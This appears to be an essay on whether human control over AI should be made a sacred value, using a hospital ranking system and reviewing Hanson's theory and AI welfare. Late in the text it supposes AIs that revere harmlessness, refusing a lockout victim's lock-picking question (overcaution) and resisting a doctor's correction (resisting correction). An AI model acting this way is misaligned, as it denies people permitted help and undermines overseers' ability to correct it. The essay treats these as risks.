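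AI money also backed both sides of the argument over regulation in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and received money from OpenAI's president, spent at least $54 million. Donors don't always get the policy they want, and Florida's new governor came out in favour of state regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting the campaign. Even so, citizens who want people to stay in control of AI depend partly on AI companies to fund their cause.

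Rulers have abused vague sacred words before. East Germany's government claimed to rule for the people without letting them choose it, but in 1989 protesters in Leipzig turned the claim against it by chanting "We are the people". Patients could hold a hospital to its own words about human control. They would have a better chance if the rule specified from the start who may overrule the machine, whom that person answers to, and how a patient can appeal. The senior doctors would then have no excuse for refusing the audit.

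### Mistakes that nobody may correct

People who make human control sacred in 2026 have to guess which powers will matter in 2050. They might protect a doctor's decision about each patient, then learn that control of the ranking rules was far more important. *Sacred values of future AIs* lists several features of sacred things, including that people are reluctant to change them except in a sudden crisis. A taboo could therefore outlast its purpose by decades, especially if people thought it disrespectful to measure how many patients it harmed.

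The usual defence of making human control sacred is that a society can lift a ban later but may never recover a power it has given away. This is a good reason for caution, but it assumes the ban can be lifted, and sacralization makes that less likely. Keeping humans in control can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient because doctors changed a good list.

The worst mistake might be to ignore the AI systems themselves. If some of them came to have feelings or interests, a rule that humans must always prevail could protect serious mistreatment of them. People seem to expect AIs to become more capable of feeling. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, found that participants attributed more emotional capacity, and more value as feeling entities, to future AIs than to current ones.

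Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of treating AIs as an alien group and wanting too much control over the values that will shape the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Earlier generations also treated rank as sacred. Kings claimed to rule by divine right, and their subjects had good reason to object.

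Final authority and moral concern are separate, however. Parents have authority over small children whose welfare matters a great deal, and the law protects animals, though they cannot vote. Humans could keep the last word over AI systems and still forbid cruelty to them. This answer works less well for an AI with its own interests and an adult's understanding, because it might have a claim to govern itself. Nobody knows whether such an AI will ever exist. It would be reckless to hand power to machines just because one might, or to forbid anyone to consider the evidence.

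### Must the reason stay secret?

A value has a publicity problem if it works only while people don't know why somebody promoted it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to recommend privately what it would be wrong to advocate openly. Bernard Williams later called this kind of view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that manages other people's beliefs. A campaign to protect self-government can hardly manage citizens' beliefs this way without contradicting its own purpose.

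Hanson claims only that people mustn't know their sacred values serve to unite them, so they could still know some of a value's other benefits. Campaigners could tell doctors to revere human control because reverence will make them harder to bribe, or they could tell doctors not to surrender a power they can't take back because they may need it. The first argument is about the benefits of an attitude. A doctor who hears it is like someone offered £1,000 to believe that it's raining, who has a reason to want the belief but no evidence of rain. The second argument is about the contract, and it gives her a reason to refuse to sign.

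Some firm norms have survived open discussion of their usefulness. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872 largely to stop landlords and candidates from bullying or bribing voters. People can know this and still be appalled if an official looks over their shoulder in the voting booth. But Britain later let anyone vote by post from home, where a relative can watch, and voters accepted some loss of secrecy for convenience.

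The ban on torture is closer to an absolute. The 1984 United Nations convention allows no exceptional circumstances, and its supporters openly argue that torture produces false confessions and spreads once governments permit it. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government tortured prisoners anyway. Its lawyers left the ban in place but defined torture so narrowly that waterboarding fell outside it. The public reasons for the ban helped critics explain what was wrong with this definition.

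Neither case refutes Hanson, because people also think torture is cruel and bribery is corrupt, whatever the results. Publicly defending a norm as useful seems harmless when people also support it for other reasons, but might destroy a norm that has no other support. Human control would therefore need defenders who sincerely believe that patients are owed a human who can be held accountable, or that citizens should govern themselves. If reporters found a memo in which campaigners called dignity a useful message, the public would be right to distrust the campaigners, and might abandon the value as well as the campaign.

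### When machines write the sermons

Even a sincere campaign would need people to teach the value to their successors, and AI may write more and more of what they teach. *Sacred values of future AIs* suggests that as AIs produce and consume more culture, the development of culture will lose touch with human welfare. This could happen without any AI arguing against human control. If AI-drafted medical textbooks always called the doctor who signs the list "the decision-maker", students might never learn that doctors once had time to change it.

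The same post considers whether AIs might develop sacred values of their own. It supposes that many different AIs will need to cooperate and that Hanson's theory applies to them as it does to people. They would then revere a value they shared, most likely helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers try to instil. The author expects reverence to make AIs worse at pursuing these values. For example, an AI might refuse to explain lock-picking to someone locked out of his own house, and never check whether its refusals prevented any harm.

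To test the idea, the author asked Claude to score how well the three values fit each of 62 features of sacred things. The values scored high on the fear of slippery slopes and the dislike of precise measurement, and low on tears and festivals. This is weak evidence, since Claude was judging values that its developer had tried to give it. The author calls the idea very speculative.

If the idea is right, revering either value could cause trouble at the hospital. A system that revered harmlessness might resist a doctor's correction because it predicted that a patient would suffer. One that revered human oversight might insist on a signature for every list and never check whether anybody had read it. But one commenter on the post thinks a society of AIs that shared these values could be much friendlier to humans than many alternatives. Another guesses that humanity will need something like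 sacred devotion from AIs to survive.

The post recommends teaching AIs why they might come to revere their values, so that they can correct the bias more easily. That may be good advice for AIs, but it suggests that human campaigners who explain themselves honestly will inspire less reverence than they hoped.

### A taboo that people can revise

A narrow taboo would do less damage if it turned out to be wrong. It could forbid institutions to give machines powers that people can't take back, but still allow AI to read scans, paint pictures or draft letters. In the hospital, it would protect the power to change the ranking rules and switch the system off, and specify who holds that power. A narrow rule is also harder to turn into a party slogan or an excuse for refusing an audit.

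The rule's defenders should publish their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. If one reason is that nobody can restore human control after a failure, tests in which people did restore it would count against the rule. Good evidence that an AI system had interests would call for a separate review of what people owe it. The hospital should also publish its best estimate each year of how many more or fewer patients die because of the rule, so that people don't keep it only because they don't know its effects.

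Revision should be possible but slow. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament approves the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. A simple calculation shows why delay helps when a wrong decision is irreversible. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a permanent transfer of power. With a review every year, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 years is

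1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

With a review every five years, there would be only four reviews, and the chance would fall to about 34%. If two independent panels had to agree each time, it would be about 4%. Panels that relied on the same company's data wouldn't be independent, so the real chance would be higher than 4%. Delay also does harm when the machine should be given the power. If the transfer would save 20 patients a year, a five-year wait could lead to 100 preventable deaths.

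Reviewers would also have to decide which arguments count. They could consider patients' lives, the ability to undo mistakes and the interests of AI systems, but disregard the hospital's savings, much as Germany's constitutional court disregarded shopkeepers' profits when it ruled on Sunday trading. The company would then have to win a public argument about safety and rights, and a lower price wouldn't help it.
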